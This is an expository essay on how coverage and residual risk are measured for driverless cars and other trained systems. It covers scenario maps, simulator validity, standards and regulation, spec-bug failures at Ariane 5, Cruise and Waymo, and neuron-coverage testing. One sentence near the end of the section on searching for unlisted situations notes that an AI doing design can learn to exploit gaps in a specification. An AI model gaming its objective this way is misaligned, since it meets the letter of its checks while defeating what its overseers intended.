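Chip teams can take their coverage buckets from a specification, but no specification lists everything that can happen on a road. Code coverage is also of little use, because a trained driving network has few branches to count. Coverage for driverless cars therefore came to describe mainly the car's surroundings, meaning the roads, the weather, the other road users and what they do.

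This change allowed engineers to measure coverage on real drives as well as on generated tests. A program searches the recordings for moments when another vehicle enters the lane ahead, then calculates the speeds, the gap between the vehicles and the other parameters. According to *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), a recorded event belongs to an existing logical scenario if all its values lie within that scenario's ranges; otherwise, the engineers may have to create a new scenario. For example, a recording might show a loose trailer rolling into the lane with no vehicle towing it. This event fits no existing scenario, so the engineers learn that their list of scenarios is incomplete. Generated tests are unlikely to reveal the omission because they come from the same list.

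Recordings also show how often each situation occurs. Generated tests cannot show this, but they can supply hundreds of examples of a situation that a fleet has recorded only twice. A report that adds the two kinds of coverage together can mislead, because a recorded cut-in shows only how the driver or software version at the time dealt with it. To test the current version, engineers have to reproduce the event in a simulator. If the current version brakes earlier than the old one did, the other vehicles will still move as recorded, even where real drivers would have reacted. The simulator then needs a model of how those drivers behave, and the result depends on that model.

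Waymo has used records of human crashes in a similar way. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This method does not require waiting for new fatal crashes, which is a large advantage over counting miles. But a collection of human crashes leaves out the situations that people handle without trouble, and a driverless car could fail in some of those.

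### Residual risk

A coverage percentage usually gives each bucket the same weight, although some situations are a thousand times as common as others. To estimate the residual risk, engineers can weight each bucket by how often the car will meet it:

R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₖpₖ + eᵤpᵤ

Here e is the exposure, the share of all situations on the road that belong to a bucket, and p is the probability that the car fails in one of them. The last term, with the subscript u, stands for every situation outside the map. Here is an example with three buckets and invented numbers:

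| Bucket | Exposure | Failure probability | Contribution | Share of the mapped risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 0.9 | 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8% |
| Ordinary cut-in | 0.099 | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8% |
| Very close cut-in at night | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 84% |

The total failure probability is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in 840,000 situations, and the rarest bucket, very close cut-ins at night, accounts for 84 per cent of it. Halving the failure probability in that bucket reduces the total by 42 per cent, whereas halving it for following traffic reduces the total by less than 4 per cent.

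Aiming tests at the rare bucket makes its faults much easier to find. On the road, a car would meet a very close night-time cut-in once in a thousand situations, so it would need about 3 million situations for a 95 per cent chance of failing in one. Simulating the cut-in 3,000 times gives the same chance.

Aimed tests are less helpful for proving that the total risk is low. If a team carries out 30 million runs without a failure, and distributes them in proportion to exposure, as in ordinary driving, the 3/n rule lets it claim with 95 per cent confidence that the mapped risk is below 10⁻⁷. If it gives each bucket 10 million runs instead, the limit rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, because the bucket with 90 per cent of the exposure gets far fewer runs. When engineers know nothing else about where the failures are, no distribution of a fixed number of clean runs gives a lower limit than one that matches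 ordinary driving. Scenario testing is useful because simulated runs are cheap, engineers find and repair faults sooner, and road tests already provide many examples of the common situations.

The exposures are also estimates. If a fleet has recorded the rare cut-in only ten times, the cut-in's true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from half to almost twice the estimate. Since this bucket dominates the total, the estimate of R could be off by nearly as much.

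The exposures in the example add up to 1, so the map covers every situation. Suppose instead that the map misses one situation in 10,000 and that the car fails in 1% of the missing situations. The last term then adds 10⁻⁶ and nearly doubles the risk, while the coverage figure stays the same. Recorded drives can put an upper limit on how common such situations are. If 30,000 randomly chosen situations all fit the map, the 3/n rule puts the missing share below one in 10,000. This works only if the software that sorts the recordings detects situations that don't fit. Even then, engineers don't know how the car would behave in a situation nobody has thought of, so they can reduce the last term but have to guess part of it.

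### When the simulator is wrong

Most of the failure probabilities come from simulation, so engineers need evidence that the simulator resembles reality. The basic method is to run the same concrete scenario twice, once on a track with measuring instruments and once in the simulator. They compare the vehicles' paths, the moment the car detected the other vehicle, the braking force and the final gap. They should decide in advance how large a difference they will accept, and use track runs that they did not use to adjust the simulator. They can also check individual parts, for example by comparing the simulated brakes with measurements from real ones.

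How accurate a simulator must be depends on the test. A simple brake model is adequate for checking whether the car signals before changing lanes, but not for testing the car's response to a close cut-in on a wet road. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a systematic method for assigning test cases to test benches, which can range from pure software to a real vehicle on a track. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) aims to automate part of setting up a suitable simulation.

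Small simulation errors matter most near the boundary between a safe stop and a crash. Suppose the simulated car can brake at 6 metres per second squared but the real one, on that road, manages only 5. In a cut-in at a closing speed of 60 km/h, the simulated car avoids a crash if the time to collision is at least 1.64 seconds (a gap of about 27 metres), while the real car needs at least 1.92 seconds (about 32 metres). Every run between these values ends in a safe stop in simulation but would end in a crash on the road. Engineers who aimed their tests well will have concentrated on these runs.

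Other errors make the coverage figure itself wrong. Many simulators save time by leaving out the cameras and giving the driving software an exact list of the objects around the car. In such a simulator, a motorcycle is as visible at night as by day. A team could fill all 108 buckets of the earlier cut-in map this way and report 100 per cent coverage, but each night run would be a copy of a day run, so the team would have tested at most 54 different situations. If the simulator also treated the three road surfaces alike, that number would fall to at most 18.

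Running more simulations doesn't correct this kind of error. If the simulator fails to reproduce a failure that occurs in one in a thousand real cut-ins, a million clean runs will give an upper limit of 3 in a million, and the true rate will be more than 300 times as high. The 3/n rule applies only to the simulated car. To apply it to the real car, engineers need a separate estimate of how often simulated and real results differ, which comes from a much smaller number of track and road tests. They have the least real data to compare for violent crashes, since a test driver can't safely repeat one, although soft dummy vehicles help somewhat.

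### What standards and regulators require

The car industry's main standard on this subject, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs although no part has broken. In a typical case, the camera works as designed but cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky. In the 2022 edition, scenarios fall into four areas, depending on whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the risk from those is acceptable too. In the formula for residual risk, the known scenarios are the bucket terms and the unknown ones are the last term. Developers themselves have to justify what level of risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough.

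UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including whether the tests cover the operational design domain and why the simulations are credible. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold after release. For example, a developer who assumed that one situation in 10,000 lies outside the map could use the fleet's recordings to keep checking that number. Neither standard prescribes a coverage percentage or a number of miles.

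The global rules of June 2026 consist of two legal texts. The final amendments on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, show that UN Regulation 185 sets conditions for approving automated passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect in countries that write it into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, describes the approach as performance-based and technology-neutral. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

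The EU regulation of 2022 was more exact. It listed traffic situations for manufacturers to consider and gave formulas for some of them, such as the cut-in. A formula lets an approval authority check a result without relying on the manufacturer's judgement, but formulas exist only for situations that somebody has already analysed. The UN approach can cover the loose trailer as well as the cut-in, but the authority's staff need enough expertise to notice when a manufacturer's map omits the trailer.

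The EU and the UN treat simulators similarly. The 2022 EU text required manufacturers to show that their simulation tools were credible before using the results as evidence. For the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers ways of assessing credibility and the car's behaviour in normal, critical and failure situations. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs and included in the text that countries voted on in June, requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. A manufacturer whose simulator gives the driving software an exact list of objects would have to disclose that, and an assessor could then ask for track tests of the night-time buckets.

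## 2015 to 2026: failures caused by missing requirements

A machine with a spec bug can meet every requirement its engineers wrote and still kill someone, because they left out a necessary one. Foretellix's *It’s the spec bugs that kill you* (2015) illustrates this with a story from the software researcher Michael Jackson. An American soldier in Afghanistan used a handheld satellite receiver to set the coordinates for an air strike, noticed that the battery was low, changed it and pressed "Fire". The device reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change, so the strike killed the soldier and three comrades.

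Hollander thinks the programmer probably built what the specification required and tested it successfully, which makes this a spec bug. A checker based on the specification would have passed the device, because such a checker can only catch implementation bugs, where the machine departs from its specification. Someone more senior needed to work out what "don't harm the operator" implied for a battery change. Hollander thinks most bugs that kill people are spec bugs, but supports this with cases rather than counts. Rozier (2016), an academic paper on formal specification, also calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in V&V of autonomous systems.

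After a failure, engineers need to know whether the coverage map had no bucket for the situation, whether the tests included the situation but no checker was set up to detect the harm, or whether the machine handled a known case badly. A failure can have more than one of these causes. Once engineers know which apply, they know whether to repair the map, the checkers, the machine or some combination.

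### A rocket, a delivery robot and a fire engine

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4. Part of that software aligned the guidance unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

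Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as its predecessor. A number related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

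The supplier followed the guidance unit's specification, although the unprotected conversion looks like an implementation bug. Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this conversion error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. On Ariane 4, the unprotected number could not get too large. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. The unit's tests therefore had no coverage bucket for Ariane 5's planned flight. Simulations of the whole rocket included the trajectory but used a software stand-in for the guidance unit, so they could not reproduce the fault. When engineers later ran the real software with the actual trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

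Hollander's example of a "true spec bug" is less clear-cut. In October 2019 a Starship delivery robot in Pittsburgh, waiting to cross the road, stopped on the ramp up to the pavement and blocked Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, from getting off the road. Hollander suggests that probably nobody had realised a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. But The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reports the manufacturer's explanation that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and a mapping error had put this one in the wrong place. By that account, the requirement existed, and the robot violated it because of the mapping error.

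The problem may have gone beyond one junction. Another wheelchair user told the local news site TribLive about being stuck behind a Starship robot that sat on a ramp through three traffic-light cycles. Whichever explanation is right, the tests probably lacked a checker for blocked ramps. A stationary robot passes any test that checks only for collisions. The engineers needed a checker that used independently measured ramp positions, because one that relied on the robot's own map would have repeated any error in that map.

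On the night of 17 August 2023, a fire engine struck a driverless Cruise car at a San Francisco junction and injured the car's passenger. (In Hollander's slides, the car hits the engine.) The engine's lights and siren were on, according to the police statement in Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). Cruise reported in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) that the car recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings had hidden the engine until it was close, and its path was harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The car braked but could not avoid the crash.

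Cruise's cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the previous seven months, which would have filled a coverage bucket for emergency vehicles, but a narrower bucket for a hidden fire engine running a red light in the wrong lane may still have been empty. The situation was not very unusual. ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* describes a video of another fire engine moving to the wrong side of the road at the same junction the next afternoon.

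Cruise's repairs suggest that the failure was caused partly by a requirement that was too lax and partly by poor implementation of an existing one. Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023) reports that the cars now slow to 70 per cent of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, even before the emergency vehicle is visible. Cruise also improved the predictions the cars already made about whether a fire engine will drive through a red light.

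### Waymo's failures in 2025 and 2026

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars also had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American car-safety regulator, describes how a software release in August 2025 brought this feature into conflict with the law. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions.

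Each rule was reasonable, but the requirements did not give staying stopped the higher priority. Waymo added that priority in the November 2025 update to 3,067 vehicles. The cars could clearly handle school buses to some extent, so Waymo presumably had coverage buckets for them. A checker that tested only whether the car stopped would have passed these runs, so it needed to keep checking until the stop arm went back in. The fault also supports Hollander's advice to verify each new version in full, because the feature had caused no such trouble until another part of the software changed.

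Incidents continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. This failure was caused by a human error, which tests of the driving software alone would miss. To find it, engineers have to treat the assistant as part of the system under test and include wrong answers among the scenarios. Hollander's 2015 essay took this approach to aircraft landings, where the system included the pilots and the air traffic controller as well as the equipment.

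In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers from the start. Comparisons are difficult because detection varies. Cameras on Austin's buses record violations, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody noticing them.

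In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), so later changes may have worked.

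The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a different kind of gap in the requirements. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

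As an invented example, suppose the assistants can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, waits stay short, but if 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 12 minutes. A test with one car would never show this, however many dark signals it included. The missing bucket was for the number of cars needing help at the same time. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so the order in which the assistants freed them could matter too.

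Other recalls in 2026 involved hazards that engineers already knew about. In April an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June Waymo recalled its software because of its behaviour around freeway construction zones. The filing (NHTSA, 2026) attributes this behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with the school buses, one sound requirement may have overridden another.

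Closed freeway lanes were still a problem in November, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering them and, separately, for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its vehicles had entered closed lanes 11 times, and Waymo was keeping them off freeways because it had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). These situations seem to have been known but hard to handle, rather than forgotten, so a fuller coverage map would not by itself have solved them.

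### Searching for situations nobody has listed

Hollander's main technique for finding spec bugs is to combine a few values from each of many risk dimensions, such as weather, road layout, other drivers' behaviour, equipment faults and passengers' requests, before examining any dimension in detail. Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017) gives the example of a car that brakes too late for a cyclist, but only in the first few seconds after a switch from manual to automatic driving. Ten thousand cyclist tests would miss this bug if they all began with the car already driving itself.

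The Cruise collision involved an emergency vehicle, the wrong lane, a red light and a blocked view. If each of these occurred independently in 1 per cent of ordinary runs, all four would coincide once in 100 million runs. If the generator gives each a 25 per cent chance instead, they coincide once in 256 runs. The real conditions are not independent, since red lights are one reason fire engines change lanes, but the gain is large either way. Engineers still have to list the individual conditions, though they don't have to think of the combination, and some of the generated combinations will be too unrealistic to be worth fixing.

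Engineers can also look for precursors, events that tend to come before harm. Hollander starts with collisions, moves back to cases with a low time to collision, and then to events such as somebody running a red light. Precursors are much more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. The first known school-bus event in Waymo's recall was a precursor, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for the bus and then continued without hurting anybody. A single near miss may be another driver's fault, so engineers often have to compare rates, for example to see whether near-collisions per kilometre have risen since last week. Looking for precursors works only if engineers know what kind of harm to expect, and counting near-collisions would not have helped with the robot on the ramp, which had none.

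Engineers also need to test at the edge of the operational design domain, especially after they change it. In response to the flood, Waymo temporarily restricted its domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads with a high risk of flooding. This quickly reduces the cars' exposure to flooding, but a sudden downpour can still flood such a road while a car is on it, so Waymo also has to test what the car does then.

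Once engineers have found a spec bug, they can ask what other failures resemble it. Hollander generalises from the stationary robot to a driverless car that stays parked in the path of a tsunami, and from there to mudslides. After the power cut, Koopman similarly argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark signals with blocked roads and failed phone networks, so a fix that only gives cars information about power cuts may not be enough.

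Some faults recur across very different machines, and engineers can keep a list of these hazard patterns. Jackson's list includes initialisation, changes of mode and mistaken identity. In a hospital, mistaken identity could mean the wrong patient or the wrong drug. A team that applied the initialisation pattern to the satellite receiver would ask what every stored value becomes after a battery change, and would easily find the fault that proved fatal. The Waymo recalls suggest another pattern, in which one requirement overrides another at the wrong moment.

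These techniques are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly examples chosen after an accident, when the relevant dimension or pattern was already known. Hollander concedes that spec bugs are obvious once found and that nobody can list them in advance. A fair trial would have engineers apply the techniques to a new machine, record what they find before release, and later count what they missed. Gaps in a specification also matter when an AI does the designing, because it can learn to exploit them.

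### The heavy tail

Koopman argued in 2018 that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may improve safety only up to a point, depending on how failures are distributed among kinds of surprise. For example, two fleets might each have one serious failure per million miles. In fleet A, ten kinds of surprise cause all the failures, and each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. In fleet B, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Both companies fix every kind of failure the first time they see it.

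Five fixes halve fleet A's failure rate but cut fleet B's by only 0.005 per cent. Even 1,000 fixes, which would take about a billion miles, would cut fleet B's rate by only 1 per cent. Almost every failure in fleet B is new, and each one looks like bad luck. This pattern is called a heavy tail, in which events are individually very rare but so numerous that together they dominate the risk.

The calculation assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. If each fix also removes 999 related kinds, five fixes make fleet B 5 per cent safer instead of 0.005 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well fixes generalise. Waymo's school-bus record is discouraging, because the November 2025 update addressed one way the violation could happen and a wrong answer from a person created another. However, Waymo's crash rates on city streets are far below those of human drivers, so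 a heavy tail has not prevented a large improvement over people in the kinds of crash that are common enough to count.

A company can check which fleet its own resembles by tracking the distance between new kinds of failure. If fixes are reducing the risk, that distance should grow. If it stays the same after hundreds of fixes, either the tail is heavy or new software is adding kinds of failure as fast as the engineers remove them. The August 2025 release shows how new software can do this.

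The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini raised a different problem in 1993: testing cannot show that a system has an extremely low failure rate. Suppose that before the tests every failure rate seems equally plausible, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. It must already have run for 99 million hours without failure to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million more. Engineers can claim more if they have strong reasons for confidence before the tests begin, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. Civil aviation aims for about one failure of the most dangerous kind per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate under the 3/n rule takes 3 billion hours without failure,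 or about 340,000 years of flight.

More computing power does not reduce the last term in the residual-risk formula, the risk from situations outside the map. Ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could complete the 30 million hours needed for the European Commission's indicative target for cars in under two weeks, but they would test only the simulated car. The simulations of the whole Ariane 5 could have run for a billion hours without revealing the fault, because they did not include the unit that failed.

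Hollander replies that verification aims only to remove as much risk as possible each week, not to be complete. Neither objection undermines this as advice on what to test next, because a team that cannot prove its car safe is still better off looking for faults where it expects many than giving up the search.

It is a weaker answer for somebody deciding whether to release the car, because that decision depends on how much risk remains. Two cars can improve at the same speed while one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other. A heavy tail also affects the weekly gains. Removing 1 per cent of the remaining risk each week cuts it by 41 per cent in a year. In fleet B, 50 fixes a week that do not generalise cut it by 2.6 per cent.

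Designers sometimes hope to avoid the problem with a fallback, an action meant to be safe in any situation the machine does not recognise. The fallback needs its own scenarios and checkers, including scenarios in which stopping, the obvious choice, is wrong. Stopping would have been right for the school bus and the flood, but in Pittsburgh and during the power cut the stopped machines were the hazard.

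## 2017 to 2026: coverage for systems that are trained rather than programmed

Many earlier driverless cars used separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. The perception program turned camera and radar data into a list of nearby objects, the prediction program estimated where each object would go, and the planner chose a path. Engineers could check the list as well as the driving. If a motorcycle cut in at night, for example, a checker could test whether it appeared on the list within half a second of coming into view, and so detect a perception failure even when the car avoided the motorcycle by luck.

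An end-to-end system doesn't have to produce such a list. One network, or several trained together, turns sensor data into a path or directly into steering and braking. An early example is Nvidia's DAVE-2, which computes a steering angle from the image of a camera behind the windscreen. If the angle is wrong, engineers can't easily tell whether the network missed the motorcycle or misjudged its speed.

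Separating perception from planning also reduces the number of tests. Suppose 1,000 combinations of light, weather and dirt on the lens affect perception, and 1,000 traffic situations affect planning. If the list perception passes to the planner contains everything the planner needs, 2,000 tests cover both programs. Without the list, there are a million combinations to consider. The saving is never quite that large because, as Hollander warns, perfect components can still make a faulty system if they were designed with different assumptions about each other.

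Training also removes most of the written specification, at least at first. Developers typically begin with imitation learning, which adjusts the network until its driving resembles recordings of good human drivers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network drives, usually in a simulator, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program is a checker that has become part of the design. If it has no penalty for blocking a wheelchair ramp, the scoring does not train the car to avoid doing so.

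Engineers can write requirements later, but connecting them to the network is hard. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* (Paardekooper and Borth, 2024) describes a gap between the symbols in which people state requirements, such as "pedestrian" or "wet road", and the statistical level at which a trained component works. It proposes bridging this gap with a probabilistic model of the operational design domain, an analysis of how the AI can fail, and a model of whether the whole system's behaviour suits its purpose. The methodology is so far only an outline.

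Driving systems now range from fully end-to-end designs to mixtures of trained and rule-based parts, and Foretellix's *AI, Autonomy, V&V and Abstractions* leaves open which will win. In either case, engineers mostly have to test the car from the outside. The company that trains the driving system often doesn't build the vehicle, and the carmaker's cameras and brakes may differ from those the supplier tested with. Hollander therefore advises carmakers to verify the combination again, ideally with a test environment supplied with the software.

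### Coverage inside a network

One response was to look for a replacement for code coverage inside the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input achieved 100 per cent code coverage for most of the networks it tested, since the same code runs whatever the input. The same input activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

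They proposed measuring the neurons instead. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, for example zero, for at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t in at least one test / all neurons

In their example, a network of eight neurons sorts pictures into cars and faces. A photograph of a red car activates five of the neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If a second picture activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 87.5 per cent.

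DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, also needed a checker, and they did not want to label thousands of pictures by hand. They compared several networks trained for the same task. If two of them still see a car in an altered photograph and the third sees a face, at least one is wrong. For three networks, the tool searches for a picture x that makes the following sum large:

F₁(x) + F₂(x) − λ₁F₃(x) + λ₂f(x)

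F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the networks' confidence in the original answer, "car", and f is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first three terms reward disagreement and the last rewards coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The tool calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the sum, changes the picture to increase it, and repeats until the networks disagree. Limits on the changes keep the pictures plausible. For instance, the tool may be allowed only to brighten or darken the whole image, or to add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

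Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total and found thousands of wrong answers, on average about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left for a photograph of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the picture slightly. The tool reports nothing when the networks agree, so it would miss a mistake shared by all three driving networks, which could happen because they were trained on the same recordings.

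It is also unclear how much neuron coverage contributed to finding the faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults were probably found by searching for inputs that fool the network. Such inputs exist almost everywhere, so a tool that looks for them will succeed whether or not it also raises coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examines an experiment by Yan and others in which a coverage-driven method did worse than one that simply followed the network's gradients towards a wrong answer.

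The measure also ignores combinations of neurons. Full coverage means only that each neuron has been active at least once, much like a chip test that has tried every individual value but few combinations. One of the driving networks in the DeepXplore experiments had 1,560 neurons, which allow 2¹⁵⁶⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Most of those patterns may never occur, but nobody knows which ones do. Later measures therefore cover neurons in combination. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes one of them, DeepCover, as adapting the aviation rule about conditions and decisions to test how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

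In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly. They changed two well-known algorithms for fooling networks so that they also raised neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, tests with higher coverage found fewer defects. The test images also looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were concentrated in fewer categories. For a car, this could mean a test set of strange images that the network nearly always classifies as a lorry. Engineers would learn little from such a set about how the network handles pedestrians.

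For ordinary code, low coverage is a useful warning that the tests are inadequate, though high coverage gives little assurance that they are good. These results suggest that increasing low neuron coverage can make the tests worse.

Researchers have continued to propose alternatives, many of which are surveyed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). In 2023 one group argued for measuring the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, partly because other studies had found little correlation between neuron coverage and test quality. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews that measure. Another approach does not measure structural coverage at all. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes surprise adequacy, which measures how differently a network behaves on a test input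 than on its training data. This seems more promising for driving, where a surprising input may show that the training data lacked a kind of situation. But a surprising input can be harmless, and the measure alone cannot identify which real situations remain untested.

Every retraining also changes the neurons, so neuron coverage measured on one version does not carry over to the next. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) mentions the burden of measuring it repeatedly and recommends combining such measures with others that do not depend on the network's structure. A map of operating conditions provides one such measure. The map stays the same when the network changes, and a regulator can read it.

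### A coverage map for collision avoidance

Aviation has gone furthest in trying to make such a map complete. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked out a method at the German Aerospace Center and tried it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They chose it partly because five variables describe an encounter:

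| Variable | Range | Buckets at first | Buckets kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The method begins by merging variables that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of rain. Stefani and colleagues skipped this step because VerticalCAS has so few variables. Next, engineers look for dependencies between the variables. Dependencies that follow from physics let them rule out some combinations with certainty. If a dependency is only statistical, they can leave out very rare combinations, but only with the certification authority's agreement.

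The width of the buckets is supposed to depend on criticality, meaning how strongly a variable, or part of its range, affects the safety of the advice. Advice that arrives half a second before a collision is useless, so it makes sense to use narrower time buckets where the pilot can still react. If engineers used half-second buckets between 20 and 40 seconds, there would be 80 time buckets instead of 60, and the full map would grow by a third. Stefani and colleagues did not test this idea. They assumed that criticality was constant, so the buckets for each variable are equally wide. Each height bucket is 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

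The full map has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 buckets. Stefani and colleagues reduced it to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice. They then removed two groups of buckets in which they reasoned there was no threat of collision.

The first group contains aircraft too far apart in height to meet in the time left. They count a vertical distance under 100 feet as a conflict, and an aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the height difference is at most

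100 + 53.3t feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the height limit is 633 feet. From about 26 seconds upwards, it exceeds 1,500 feet and rules nothing out. The second group contains aircraft moving apart vertically, for example because one's own aircraft is below the other and descending. Removing this group halves the map, and the height limit removes about a fifth of what remains, leaving 76,416 buckets. Together, these steps give the study's reduction of roughly 60 per cent.

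Most of the saving comes from the earlier simplification, which keeps one variable fixed and ignores another without physical justification. If testing each bucket took one second, the full map would take 640 days, the simplified one 53 hours, and the final reduced one 21 hours. But an aircraft that is descending away from a level neighbour may not escape one that is descending faster, and the simplified tests would miss a fault that appears only after a certain piece of previous advice. Stefani and colleagues explain that they were interested in the geometry of the encounter, and that the previous advice mainly keeps the system from changing its advice too often.

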